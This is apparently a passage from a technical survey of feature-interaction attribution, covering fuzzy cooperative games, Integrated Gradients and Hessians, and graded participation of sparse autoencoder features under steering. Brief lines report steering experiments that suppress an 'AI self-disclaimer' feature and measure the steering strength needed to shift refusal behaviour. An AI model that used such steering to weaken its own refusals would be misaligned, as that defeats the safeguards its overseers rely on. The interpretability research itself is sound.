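A pair's interaction strength is the root mean square of its table. For ten features with five bins each, the fit has 761 free parameters, so a few thousand data points may be enough.

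If the nine inputs of the two-unit network are equally common, the pair's table is:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The mixed differences of this table's four cells are again 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the table keeps the whole pattern. The strength is 0.27, compared with 0 for the linear model. Like the absolute index, the strength has no sign. The model with redundancy at low levels in the previous table has the same strength, although every number in its table has the opposite sign.

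#### Comparison with SHAP-type interactions

Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five estimators of Shapley-based interactions, including Faith-Shap, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ. They scored how well each method ranked the five strongest pairs, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The last two rows use small networks trained on features from an image model (ResNet-18) and a language model (BERT).

| Inputs | ORACLE | Best SHAP-type method |
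|---|---|---|
| Five artificial on/off factors | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise of an airfoil, five physical inputs | 0.909 | 0.799 |
| kin8nm, a regression task with eight inputs | 0.992 | 0.945 |
| Eight features from ResNet-18 | 0.719 | 0.926 |
| Eight features from BERT | 0.812 | 0.965 |

ORACLE did best on tables with a few meaningful inputs and clearly worse on features taken from inside other networks. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker results to binning, because these features mix many properties and the output can change a lot within one bin.

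ORACLE's wins are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the test defines the true strengths by an analysis of variance, which is what ORACLE estimates. The SHAP-type methods estimate something else. The artificial factors also have only two levels, so the test provides no evidence about partial levels. For the airfoil, ORACLE's 95% confidence interval (0.69 to 1.00) overlaps heavily with that of its closest rival (0.59 to 1.00), although Kim and colleagues describe ORACLE's intervals as consistently above the others. The SHAP-type methods also had a fixed sampling budget and might have done better with a larger one.

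The losses are harder to dismiss, because ORACLE did worse on a target defined in its own terms. They also matter more for neural networks, where the most interesting partly active features are internal. The intervals overlap for BERT too, but the gap is larger for ResNet-18.

The target strengths use conditional averages, so correlated inputs can introduce interactions that the model does not compute. For the model from the first section that outputs $b^2$ and ignores $a$, the target's interaction at $(5,5)$ is −22.5, the same false redundancy as under conditional absence. ORACLE's joint fit can avoid this error if the data contain enough combinations of $a$ and $b$, because a table for $b$ alone is then sufficient.

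This may be why a simpler variant, which averages the outputs for each pair separately, scored better on the airfoil data (0.986 against 0.909). Separate averages follow the definition of the target more closely, and they include any interaction that comes only from the correlations.

More levels do not always help, either. On the airfoil data, ORACLE scored 0.907 with three bins per feature, 0.980 with five, 0.875 with seven and 0.853 with nine. With more bins, each combination contains fewer data points, so the numbers in the tables become less reliable. An analyst who can run the network at any input could fill the sparse cells with new evaluations, but this would test the network on combinations that the data may never contain.

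## Games with continuous participation, and gradient methods

A multichoice game gives each feature a few levels of participation, while a fuzzy game allows any level from 0 to 1. A fuzzy coalition is a list of levels, one per feature, such as (0.5, 0.8). The game assigns a worth to every list, and the worth is 0 when every feature is at level 0. Ordinary coalitions are the lists that contain only 0s and 1s.

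Butnariu and Kroupa (2007), in *Shapley mappings and the cumulative value for n-person games with fuzzy coalitions*, trace partial membership to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, who used it as a technical tool for studying games with infinitely many players. Jean-Pierre Aubin began to study fuzzy games in their own right in 1974. Two related theories are easy to confuse with his. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014) lets players divide themselves among several coalitions at once. Mareš and Vlach (2004), in *Fuzzy Classes of Cooperative Games with Transferable Utility*, keep every player fully in or out of a coalition and make the coalition's worth uncertain instead.

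### Worths from a formula and worths from the network

Many fuzzy games start from an on/off game and use a formula for the levels in between, as the Choquet integral and the multilinear extension do. Butnariu and Kroupa study another formula, in which only players at exactly the same level work together:

$$v(A) = \sum_{t} w(t)\, v(A_t).$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of players at level $t$, and $w$ is a weight that is 0 at level 0 and 1 at level 1. The paper's example is a group of investors who each put a share of their capital into a venture. Investors who put in the same share accept the same risk, so the formula groups them together. With $w(t) = t$, a two-feature AND is worth 0.5 when both features are at level 0.5. It is worth 0 when one feature is at 0.5 and the other is at 0.8, or even 0.51.

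For these games, Butnariu and Kroupa prove that only one rule extends Shapley's axioms to every fuzzy coalition. It gives each player their Shapley value in the game among players at the same participation level, multiplied by the weight for that level. Integrating a player's payoff over all fuzzy coalitions gives $v(\{i\})\int_0^1 w(t)\,dt$, which depends only on what the player is worth alone, because randomly chosen levels almost never coincide and nearly every player is in a group of one. In one of their examples, two players are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. With $w(t) = t$, each player's total is 1/2, the same as if the pair were worth 2, so the totals do not reflect the synergy.

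Butnariu and Kroupa point out that a fuzzy game of this kind and its on/off game "completely determine each other". The formula therefore adds no new observations, and neither do the Choquet integral and the multilinear extension.

A network's own outputs, minus the baseline output, also form a fuzzy game, and the worths in that game are measurements.

### An index for the whole cube

Marichal and Mathonet (2011), in *Measuring the Interactions Among Variables of Functions over the Unit Hypercube*, define an interaction index for measured games of this kind. They approximate the game by a polynomial in which no feature has a power above 1, choosing the coefficients to minimize the squared error averaged over all participation levels in the cube. To score a group of features, they allow terms with at most as many features as the group, and the score is the coefficient of the group's product.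 For a pair, this is the coefficient of $x_i x_j$. Averaging the error over only the corners of the cube would give the Banzhaf interaction index.

The coefficient has a simple formula:

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = 12^{|S|} \int_{[0,1]^d} f(x) \prod_{i \in S} \left(x_i - \tfrac12\right) dx.$$

The formula follows because the functions $\sqrt{12}\,(x_i - \tfrac12)$ and their products have variance 1 over the cube and are uncorrelated, so one can compute each coefficient separately. For a pair, the formula gives an output a positive weight when both levels are above one half or both are below it, and a negative weight when only one is above. The mixed difference uses the same signs at the four corners of the square.

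If the function is smooth enough, the index is also a weighted average of the mixed derivative, with weight $6x(1-x)$ for each feature in the group, where $x$ is the feature's level. The weight is 1.5 at level 0.5 and falls to 0 at levels 0 and 1, so the index mostly reflects the derivative at intermediate levels.

A third version needs no derivatives, which makes it suitable for networks with ReLU units and for decision trees:

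1. Draw two random levels for each feature in the pair and one for every other feature.
2. Compute the pair's mixed difference between its lower and higher levels, which takes four model runs.
3. Average over many draws and divide by 1/9, the average area of the rectangles between the levels.

For the function $x_1x_2\max(0,\,10x_3-9)$, the continuous-participation index of features 1 and 2 is 0.05, which is their true average interaction, while the on/off index is 0.5.

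The index can also show how much a formula adds to a game. The next table lists four functions that agree with a two-feature AND at the corners. The first three are fuzzy games built by formula, and the last is a unit that a network could contain.

| Function | Output at levels 0.5 and 0.8 | Index of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Multilinear extension | 0.4 | 1 |
| Choquet integral | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Butnariu and Kroupa's formula, $w(t) = t$ | 0 | 0 |
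| Network unit $\max(0,\, x_1+x_2-1)$ | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The same on/off game therefore has an index of 0, 1 or 1.2, depending on the formula. The index is a single average that quite different functions can share, so the match between the Choquet integral and the network unit is not evidence that the integral describes the unit well.

#### Why the two-unit network scores 0

Marichal and Mathonet define the dual of a function $f$ as $1 - f(1-x)$, where $1-x$ means that every level $x_i$ becomes $1 - x_i$. They prove that taking the dual reverses the sign of every pair's index. The minimum of two levels has an index of 1.2, so its dual, the maximum, has an index of −1.2. A function that is its own dual must therefore have an index of 0 for every pair.

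Halving the two-unit network's output, so that it runs from 0 to 1, makes the network its own dual. Before halving, the outputs at $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(2-x_1,\, 2-x_2)$ always add up to 2. For example, the output is 0 at (1, 0) and 2 at (1, 2). Each synergy at low levels cancels with an equally strong redundancy at the mirror-image point, as it did across the cells of the multichoice game.

The interaction does change the scores of single features. Each feature has an index of 1.625 in the two-unit network and 1 in the linear model $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The best fit to the network is $-0.625 + 1.625(u_1+u_2)$, where the levels $u_1$ and $u_2$ are half the feature values. This fit has no interaction term, yet it explains 96% of the variance of the output. Marichal and Mathonet suggest using the share of variance explained to measure how good such a fit is. It works well for that purpose but would be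 a poor test for interactions.

Dividing the square into four smaller ones recovers the pattern. If both features vary only between 0 and 1, and the levels are rescaled to that range, the pair's index is 1.2. If both vary between 1 and 2, it is −1.2. In the other two quarters it is 0.

### From random arrivals to gradients

Another approach uses slopes. Butnariu and Kroupa give an example in which Aubin's own value for a fuzzy game is its gradient at full participation, meaning how fast the worth changes with each player's level. At a kink, where there is no single gradient, the value is a set of slopes. The gradient at the end point would explain the two-unit network badly. The output is flat near (2, 2), so both features would score 0, although together they raised the output from 0 to 2.

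The Aumann-Shapley value, which Aumann and Shapley published in 1974, averages the slopes over the whole way from no participation to full participation. In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied it to neural networks under the name Integrated Gradients. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, feature $i$ gets

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

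Integrated Gradients uses the straight path on which all features rise in proportion, and its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. In practice, one computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the path and takes the average. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses second derivatives to search for sets of interacting features in image classifiers, calls Integrated Gradients one of the most widely used methods for scoring features.

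#### Splitting features into small parts

The Shapley value becomes Integrated Gradients when the players are infinitely small. Suppose we cut each feature into $m$ equal parts and let all the parts arrive in random order. If $m$ is large, then when a fraction $t$ of all the parts has arrived, about the same fraction of each feature is present. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) describes this as a perfect sample of the players. The input is then close to the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the full input. The next part of feature $i$ changes that feature by a small step, which changes the output by about the step times the slope in feature $i$ at this point. As $m$ grows, the sum of these changes over all the parts of feature $i$ approaches the integral that defines Integrated Gradients.

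Suppose we explain the function $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 1, and feature 2's share of it depends on how much of feature 1 is present as each part of feature 2 is added.

| Parts per feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| Infinitely many (Integrated Gradients) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

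The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients differ much more on $x_1^{100}x_2$, an example from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 to feature 1 and 1/101 to feature 2, in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split unsophisticated and the 100-to-1 split much more equitable.

Which split is better seems to depend on the question. Raising $x_1$ by 1% increases the output by about 170%, while raising $x_2$ by 1% increases it by 1%, so the gradient split is the better guide to small changes. But if either feature drops to its baseline of 0, the output also drops to 0, so a score of 1/101 would badly mislead a user who wants to know what happens when a feature is missing.

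#### Costs, limits and uniqueness

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses Integrated Gradients for inputs with many variables because it avoids the exponential computation that the Shapley value requires. The paper also proves that the two methods agree under certain conditions. For example, they agree on the multilinear extension, because each feature has a power of at most 1 in every term, and features with equal powers get equal shares of that term.

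However, the model needs a gradient along the path. Sundararajan and Najmi note that this excludes tree ensembles. Kinks can also leave the scores undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that this happens for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the whole path runs along the kink.

Like the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients has a uniqueness theorem. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) re-examined the original claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports counterexamples to those claims and gives four corrected versions. One version uses linearity, efficiency and three other axioms. The first is that changing a feature's units must not change the scores. The second is that no score may be negative if the model's output never falls as features rise. The third, proportionality, is that if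 the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is 0, the scores must be proportional to the features' values.

The two-unit network depends only on the sum of its features, so proportionality applies. At (2, 1), where the output is 2, Integrated Gradients gives the features 4/3 and 2/3, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. At (2, 2), both methods give each feature 1, the same as in the linear model, even though Integrated Gradients uses the slopes at partial levels. Those slopes are 0 for the first quarter of the path, 1 for the middle half and 0 for the last quarter, and their average happens to equal the linear model's constant slope of 1/2.

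### Integrated Hessians

To score pairs, Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to itself. The score of feature $i$ is a function of the input, so one can ask how much feature $j$ contributed to that score. They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different features, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

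A similar formula gives $\Gamma_{ii}$, the part of feature $i$'s score left after subtracting its interactions. The sum of $\Gamma_{ij}$ over all $i$ and $j$ is the output minus the baseline output. Because $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$ are equal, a pair's total contribution is $2\Gamma_{ij}$.

Every point used in the double integral lies on the straight line between baseline and input. The point a fraction $s$ of the way along gets a total weight of $-s\ln s$. This weight is 0 at both ends and greatest at $s = 0.37$, so interactions closer to the baseline generally get more weight.

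In the two-unit network, explained at (2, 2), the path reaches the synergy a quarter of the way along, where the first unit switches on, and the redundancy three quarters of the way along, where the second unit switches on. The weights at these points are 0.347 and 0.216. The difference is 0.131, so the pair gets +0.26 counting both orders, and each feature gets 0.87.

So the method distinguishes the network from the linear model, whose pair gets 0. It also distinguishes the network from the model with the opposite pattern, $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-3)$, whose pair gets −0.26. The signed and absolute indices for multichoice games gave the network and this opposite model the same scores.

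The network's synergy is no stronger than its redundancy, and the size of the +0.26 score comes from the weights. A reader who sees only the score will probably assume there is mild synergy and no redundancy.

#### Smoothing the kinks

A ReLU unit computes $\max(0, z)$, so a network of these units consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. Its second derivatives are 0 within each piece and don't exist at the kinks, where all the interaction occurs. A program that evaluated the formula directly would return 0 for every interaction in any ReLU network.

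Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each unit with the smooth SoftPlus curve, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, before computing the explanation. The network needs no retraining. A larger $\beta$ brings the curve closer to the original unit but concentrates the second derivatives in a narrower band, so the calculation needs more points on the path. For a network with one layer, they prove an upper bound on the number of points needed, which grows with $\beta^2$. With $\beta = 10$, the pair in the two-unit network gets 0.256, compared with 0.262 in the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

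They find that fewer than 300 points are generally enough for the scores to add up approximately to the output, and about 50 are often enough.

#### What the experiments found

Speed is the clearest advantage of Integrated Hessians, which can compute many second derivatives in parallel on a graphics processor. Janizek and colleagues computed all pairwise scores for 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. They estimated that for inputs with 500 features, a sampling method for the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples, so they did not let it finish.

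To test accuracy, the researchers created data with ten features and a label that was the sum of 20 pairwise interactions of random strength. Each interaction was the product, maximum or minimum of two features, or the hyperbolic tangent or cosine of their sum. A small network learned the labels almost perfectly. Each method then ranked the interactions. The researchers destroyed the interactions in that order by multiplying each one in the label by random noise, and retrained the network as they went. The error rises quickly if the ranking is good.

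Integrated Hessians did better than all the heuristic methods, including the detection step of Archipelago, on all five forms. It did about as well as estimates of the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index, which use only on/off participation. The results are therefore good evidence that Integrated Hessians finds strong interactions with less computation, but they are not evidence that partial levels improve the ranking. The test included no interactions among three or more features.

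For the network that outputs a high value when exactly one of two features is on, integrating along a path detects an interaction that the second derivative at the input would miss. With both features on, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0. Integrated Hessians gives +5.48 to each feature alone and −5.48 to each order of the pair, so the four values sum to 0. The output is flat near all four on/off combinations, so the second derivative at the input would be 0.

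The other examples use real data. Janizek and colleagues trained DistilBERT to classify film reviews, and it reached an accuracy of 0.907. In the phrase "painfully funny", "painfully" had a negative score but a large positive interaction with "funny".

In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", each adjective interacted negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interacted positively with one another. Janizek and colleagues explain the positive scores as saturation, meaning that once a review contains several negative words, another one changes little. The adjectives are thus redundant, but their interaction is positive because each lowers the output and together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. The usual reading of a negative interaction as redundancy applies when features raise the output.

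They also trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells from patients responded to pairs of drugs. The drug Venetoclax was the most important of the 1,235 features, but its effect varied, partly because of a negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin. External data confirmed this interaction ($p = 0.0002$). It tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer genes. Gene activity is a continuous feature, so this is a natural use for the method. However, the interaction scores are in the thousandths, while Venetoclax's own scores reach the tenths.

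### Credit that goes to the wrong group

The product $x_1x_2$ is 0 whenever either feature is 0, so it would ordinarily count as a pure interaction, but Integrated Hessians assigns half of it to single features. At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients first gives each feature 1/2. Applying it again splits each half equally between the two features, which leaves 1/4 for each feature alone and 1/2 for the pair.

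*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through the same procedure with the Shapley value applied to itself, and half of a pure interaction is again assigned to single features, so gradients are not the cause.

The effect can be extreme when the exponents are unequal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the general rule for a monomial $x_1^{m_1}x_2^{m_2}\cdots$ whose exponents sum to $M$. A pair of features gets the fraction $2m_im_j/M^2$, and a single feature gets $m_i^2/M^2$. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, feature 1 gets 98% and the pair gets 2%, even though feature 1 has no effect alone.

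Their augmented version fixes this by giving every feature and every pair the value of its own synergy function at the input, and using Integrated Hessians only to divide up the interactions among three or more features. The whole of $x_1x_2$ then goes to the pair.

This fixes the oddity, but for a model with two features it again removes the partial levels from the explanation. A synergy function evaluated at the input is an ordinary dividend, which depends only on the corners. With two features, nothing is left for the gradients to divide, so the augmented version gives 0 to the pair in the two-unit network and 1 to each feature.

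In larger models, gradients still affect how the method divides interactions among three or more features. The table shows three ways to divide $x_1^2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) when only single features and pairs get scores. Sum of Powers, another method from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, assigns interactions among three or more features only to pairs, but takes the exponents into account.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 or 3 | Pair with feature 1 | Pair of 2 and 3 |
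|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend Integrated Hessians and its augmented form to groups of any size. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) also develops a general theory of interactions from Integrated Gradients.

#### Monomials determine the method

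Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the scores a method gives to monomials determine its scores for all analytic functions, which are functions that equal their Taylor series near each point. The theorem assumes that the method is linear and continuous, meaning that as the Taylor polynomials around the baseline approach the model, their scores approach the model's scores.

In the proof, linearity determines the scores of a Taylor polynomial because the polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials. Continuity then determines the model's scores as the limit of the polynomials' scores.

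Integrated Gradients is therefore the only such method that divides each monomial in proportion to its powers. The Shapley value also fits the scheme, as the method that divides each monomial equally among its features. The theorem does not determine which method to choose, because that depends on how credit for a product like $x_1^{100}x_2$ should be split between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Smoothed ReLU networks are analytic, unlike the originals, but their Taylor series need not converge all the way from the baseline to the input, which leaves a gap in the argument. For example, if we smooth the unit $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ with $\beta = 10$, its series around (0, 0) converges only while the features add up to less than about 1.05. The conclusion still holds for Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians, because other polynomials can approximate the smoothed unit and its derivatives over the whole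 square, and the scores depend continuously on those derivatives.

### One path or the whole cube

Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians use only points on the straight line from the baseline to the input. If all features start at 0 and end at the same value, they stay equal along this line, so it never includes a point where one is high and another is low. For example, feature 2 blocks feature 1 in the unit $\max(0,\,x_1-x_2-1)$. When each feature is either 0 or 2, the unit outputs 1 at (2, 0) and 0 at the other three points. The unit stays off along the whole line from (0, 0) to (2, 2), so every gradient is 0 and both methods assign 0 to each feature and to the pair. An on/off game detects the blocking because it also evaluates the unit at (2, 0).

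The table compares the pair's score under three methods, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2).

| Model | Corners only (mixed difference) | Whole cube (Marichal and Mathonet) | One path (Integrated Hessians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-unit network | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Opposite pattern | 0 | 0 | −0.26 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2 + 0.13x_1x_2$ | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| $\max(0,\,x_1-x_2-1)$ | −1 | −0.83 | 0 |
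| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third model has a weak synergy of constant strength, and Integrated Hessians gives it the same score as the two-unit network. Marichal and Mathonet's index covers the whole square, so it detects the blocking in the fourth model, but it cannot distinguish the first two models from the last.

Averaging over more paths would help with the blocking. Janizek and colleagues describe a variant, Expected Hessians, that draws many baselines from the data and averages the results. From a baseline of (1.5, 0), the path to (2, 2) crosses the kink of the blocking unit, and the pair gets −0.49. In a test on artificial data with products of features, drawing baselines from a distribution detected interactions better than using any single baseline they tried. But the average is still one number per pair, so a synergy on one path can cancel a redundancy on another.

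## Whether a participation level describes a partly active feature

The activations inside a network are graded, so they seem best suited to a game with participation levels. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, simpler network to split a layer's activations into features that are easier to name.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a layer's activation vector as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few for each input. A feature $i$ with activation $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ contributes $z_i d_i$ to the sum, and $z_i$ is usually 0 or positive. A transcoder predicts later activations from earlier ones, and in a cross-layer transcoder each feature writes to several later layers. A crosscoder uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once.

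With any of these tools, an analyst can treat a feature's activation, divided by some full value, as its participation level. The case for doing so depends on four premises:

1. Each feature has a meaningful zero and a meaningful full level.
2. The network actually visits the levels in between.
3. Changing one feature while the others stay fixed is a fair intervention.
4. The output depends on the level in a way that the corners do not predict.

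### What counts as zero and as full

Zero is the easier end of the participation scale to interpret, because most SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so an inactive feature is a normal state for the network. The analyst still has to decide what else to keep. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) subtract the absent features' contributions from the original activation and keep the rest, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. With every feature present, this gives the original activation. *MinShap* (2026), a Shapley-based method for finding redundant features, decodes only the features that are present, so with every feature present it gives the SAE's approximation instead.

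The full level is more arbitrary. On/off studies often use a feature's activation on the input being explained as the full level. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) sets features that signal a hazard to once or twice their mean activation on correctly detected cases. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) scales its interventions by the mean non-zero activation, because the same raw strength can have different effects in different models.

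The choice of full level can change the sign of an interaction. Suppose the inputs of the two-unit network are the activations of two internal features, which can exceed 2. As before, the pair's mixed difference is 1 with a full level of 1 and 0 with a full level of 2. With a full level of 4, it is $2 - 2 - 2 + 0 = -2$. A graded game handles this better than an on/off game because raising the full level can add cells to the grid without changing the existing ones.

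### Which levels the network visits

Activations vary from one input to the next, so intermediate levels are common, but some may never occur. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE in which each feature has a learned threshold and its activation is either 0 or above that threshold. If the threshold is 30% of the full level, a participation level of one quarter never occurs. Two features can also each take many levels but rarely be high at the same time.

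Steering experiments, which add a feature's direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour, usually go well beyond the normal range. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) added a multiple of a feature's unit-length direction at every token. For the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, the multiples ran from −1,000 to 1,000, while the activation vector had an average length of about 1,577.

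Their top-ranked feature, labelled "philosophy of mind", had a mean activation only about 12 higher in introspective answers than in recipes and car-repair instructions. If the SAE's own directions have a length near 1, as is usual, an addition of 500 is about 40 times that difference. Activations at single tokens can be much higher than the mean, but the added amounts probably exceed most of them too. Large negative multiples push a feature below zero, although its SAE activation is never negative. Most points on these steering curves therefore lie outside the 0-to-1 range of participation levels.

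Text tends to break down when a feature is set far outside its normal range. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. Stronger steering made the output match the intended kind better, but large strengths made it less fluent.

The damage can be hard to notice. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added 500 times the direction of a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", a standard check for broken text flagged none of the 96 answers. But vocabulary variety had fallen to 46% of its usual value, and only 12 answers passed a stricter check for repetition.

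#### Words and image patches at half strength

When a word's participation level scales its embedding, a level of 0.5 does not correspond to half a word. Llama and many other language models rescale the vector at each position to a standard size before each layer processes it. Halving the embedding therefore leaves the input to the first attention layer almost unchanged, while setting it to zero removes the word. The halving does matter later, because the layers add their results to a smaller vector. The fractional word durations that Marro and colleagues tested have a clearer meaning.

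Blurring an image patch removes fine detail first and leaves the colour and broad shapes. A half-blurred patch of fur may have lost all of its texture and kept all of its colour, so a single level for the patch describes neither. Fading the patch towards its average colour ends at the same point as blurring it completely, but lowers all the contrast evenly on the way. Blurring and fading can therefore give the same on/off game but different graded games. One advantage of blurring is that photographs often contain out-of-focus areas.

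### Changing one feature while the others stay fixed

The rescaling that makes half-strength words awkward also makes each internal feature's contribution depend on the others. Suppose two features point in perpendicular directions and contribute lengths of 3 and 4, for a total length of 5. After rescaling to length 1, they contribute 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst removes the first feature, the second's contribution rises to 1. This is a real interaction, since the network would respond the same way if the first feature became inactive by itself.

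Steering one feature also changes other features in later layers. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict these changes before steering. An analyst should normally let the later features change, because the first feature affects the output partly through them.

Features in the same layer that usually rise and fall together are a bigger problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that an SAE may split one direction, such as colour, into several features that each respond to colour in a particular context. In standard SAEs, 26.1% of the ten most dominant features had a near-duplicate among the other dominant features, with a cosine of at least 0.7 between their directions. If two such features each supply half of a concept, halving one leaves the concept at three quarters of its strength. Merging near-duplicates into one player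 before building the game would help.

The same participation level can also mean different things for different features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures how strongly one has to steer a feature before a model's refusal behaviour crosses a set threshold. A feature whose direction had many close neighbours needed much weaker steering than an isolated feature.

### How the output responds to the level

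Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found several shapes of response in Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a disclaimer or philosophical vocabulary.

| Feature label and measure | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Humans creating art", philosophical vocabulary | 0 | 9.7 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 91.7 |
| "AI self-disclaimer", disclaimers | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |
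| "Metaphysical questions", philosophical vocabulary | 2.8 | 18.1 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 1.4 |

The first feature rises to a plateau. For the second, disclaimers are most common without steering, and at +500 the model switches to a contemplative voice, though mostly in repetitive text. The final drop in the last row reflects broken output, since 88.9% of those answers were word loops or gibberish.

Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner example. Subtracting 200 times a similar feature's direction lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary was as varied as usual.

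In Llama-3.1-8B, steering one feature had a threshold-like effect. Steering by up to +5 never introduced the feature's vocabulary into answers about recipes, engines or tyres. At +10, the vocabulary appeared in 50% to 80% of the answers, and most of the text was still coherent. If the effect had been linear between 0 and +10, the vocabulary would have appeared in 25% to 40% of answers at +5.

However, part of this threshold may come from the measure, which records only whether certain words appear in an answer. The probabilities of those words could have risen gradually before any of them appeared.

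*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found a more regular response. Its attribution scores continued to predict the effect of steering as the steps grew. The paper had defined a breakdown in advance as an error of more than half the score for most task-feature pairs in three of four models, and no step size produced one. This suggests a roughly linear response, but the test is lenient, since predictions that were always wrong by 40% would have passed.

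Ma and colleagues normally switched features fully on or off and fitted an additive model without interaction terms. In nine settings, they also tried lowering the "absent" features to half their activation instead of zero. In eight of these, the additive model explained a larger share of the variation in the output at half activation than at zero.

This result could have occurred even if the corners predicted every partial level perfectly, so it does not show that interactions are weak at partial levels. For example, the multilinear extension reproduces the product $x_1x_2$ exactly from its corners. The best additive model of this product misses a third of the variance when each feature is either 0 or 1, but only about 5% when each is either 0.5 or 1. A direct test of the fourth premise would compare the half-strength outputs with predictions made from the corners.

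The evidence for that premise is therefore good for strong steering and thin for levels between 0 and 1.

### Interactions between internal features

Ma and colleagues ran their main experiments on three language models and six behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one token and ran the language model on 384 random coalitions of them. They used 256 coalitions to fit models of the output and the other 128 to test the fit.

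At the main layers, which were fairly late in each network, the additive model left a median of 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance unexplained, depending on the setting. In earlier layers, it left 11% to 28% unexplained for the three behaviours traced through the network, partly because more of the network follows an early layer, which gives features more chances to interact. Adding terms for pairs of features improved the predicted ranking of coalitions in all 18 settings. The ideal coefficients of these terms are Banzhaf interaction indices, up to a constant factor.

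The amount of interaction also depends on how one defines the features, so a pair's interaction index partly reflects the SAE. When Ma and colleagues replaced the SAE's directions with random rotations of them in the same space, the additive model did worse in every setting. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the share it missed rose from 2.2% to 12.0%.

Interactions were much stronger when 16 published steering directions were added, in different combinations, to Llama-3.1 8B. For Llama's accuracy on a set of exam-style questions, the additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the model with pairwise terms left 39%. These directions were spread over many layers, so their strength may not be the only reason the interactions were stronger.

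These tests all measure interactions in the network's output. *PolySAE* (2026) instead adds interaction terms to the SAE, where they help reconstruct the activations.

#### FAP-Synergy

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, use interactions to decide which cross-layer transcoder features to keep. They first rank the features by a gradient-based score. Their method, FAP-Synergy, then looks at features near the cut-off and tests each with eight features from the top of the list, using

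$$\mathrm{Syn}(a,b) = M(\{a,b\}) - M(\{a\}) - M(\{b\}).$$

$M$ measures how much of the original behaviour the features recover relative to a baseline. If nothing is recovered when both are absent, this is the pair's mixed difference. Gradients are used only for the first ranking. In the synergy test, each feature is either present or absent, never scaled.

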